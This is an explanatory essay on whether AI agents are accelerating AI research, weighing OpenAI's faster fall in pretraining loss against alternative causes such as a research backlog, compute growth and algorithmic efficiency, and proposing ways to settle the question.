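OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that they hadn't seen in training. In a post for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Loss is a logarithm, so these declines are equivalent to the model choosing among about 2% and 14% fewer equally likely tokens each year, respectively.

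Progress sped up in February 2026, when OpenAI's researchers were starting to rely heavily on agents, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points to a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, then described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, progress had been unusually slow and is now catching up.

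The next few models should help decide between these explanations. If a backlog is responsible, the loss should soon go back to falling more slowly as the backlog runs out, whereas if agents are responsible, the loss should keep falling fast.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) compares public models using the ECI and METR's own index, neither of which shows a matching change in trend. The Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a model might predict text much better than its predecessor without scoring much higher on tests where both can reason at length.

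Capability can also rise without a fall in pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index to GPT-4o's 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training, so a sevenfold change in its slope doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole is seven times as fast.

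### Subtracting the other causes

Compute, research staff, training methods and AI assistance all grew over the same few years. To find how much of an acceleration came from AI, a company has to estimate what the other factors contributed and subtract it. Anthropic did this in the Mythos Preview system card. It estimated the contributions of human research and training compute, then concluded that AI's effect was well short of a doubling.

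An error in any of the other estimates carries over into AI's share. Suppose a company's progress goes from 14 to 28 index points a year. It attributes 5 of the extra 14 points to more chips, 3 to more staff and 3 to a new training method, which leaves 3 for AI. If the training method actually added 5 points, AI's share falls to 1. The causes also overlap. Agents may have helped to find the new method, and the extra chips may have been useful only because agents had prepared more experiments.

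This is why METR's guess at AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration (perhaps 80%) is so far from Tadepalli's calculation (possibly less than half).

OpenAI's November report included a series of capability-index scores, which it listed as an output of research along with lines of code and experiments. Of the three, only the index measures how good the models are, so it is a useful check on the others, though it can't show why the scores went up. If agents' activity quadruples while the scores rise at their old rate, most of the activity isn't improving the models, or hasn't yet. OpenAI had already said in September that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of activity.

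### Better methods and who found them

Algorithmic efficiency is a closer measure of what researchers contribute, because it excludes growth in training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that it was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, if training a model took 6,000 chips, training an equally capable one a year later would take 1,000 chips for the same length of time.

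Other estimates in this debate run from threefold to tenfold. The difference has large consequences. Using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 index points for each doubling of effective compute, we can work out roughly how much of the 14 points a year comes from better methods:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Points from better methods | Points left for more training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7 | 7 |
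| 6-fold | 12 | 2 |
| 10-fold | 15 | none |

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written by Anthropic's chief science officer and dated 4 December, gives some support to the lower rows. It reports that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders had been crediting chips with gains that came from better methods.

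We would expect this if AI were speeding up research, since agents help to find better methods and can't make more chips, but people find better methods too. Kaplan's "recent years" include a long period when agents were of little use, so algorithmic progress was already important without them. The low operation counts also cover only the training of each model. A company might use many times as much compute on the experiments that led to it, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

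A high rate of algorithmic progress doesn't mean that the rate is rising. If efficiency improved sixfold in 2023 and sixfold again in 2026, the rate was the same in both years. Comparing an old estimate of threefold with a newer one of sixfold doesn't show that progress accelerated, because the researchers used different methods.

### What would settle it

The clearest sign that AI is speeding up its own improvement would be progress that keeps getting faster while compute and staff grow at the same rates as before. Suppose a company's research compute still triples every year and its staff still grows by half, as they did before it had useful agents. If its models then gained 14 points in one year, 20 in the next and 30 in the year after, neither chips nor hiring could explain the acceleration. A new training method could explain one of those increases, but repeated increases would need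 a new method each time. The evidence would be stronger if the increases also appeared in tests that companies don't train for, such as WeirdML.

Comparing companies would also help show whether agents are the cause. If they are, companies that hand over more of their research to agents should speed up more, after a delay of perhaps six months to a year. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how much of their AI R&D is done by AI and how they divide their compute. If they also published staff numbers, outsiders could start to make this comparison.

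A company could run an experiment to get an answer without waiting for the finished model. It could give half of its research teams last year's agents for three months, keep everyone's chips the same, and count how many of each group's ideas survive testing and go into the next large training run. If the new agents do help, the teams using the old ones would work more slowly during the experiment.
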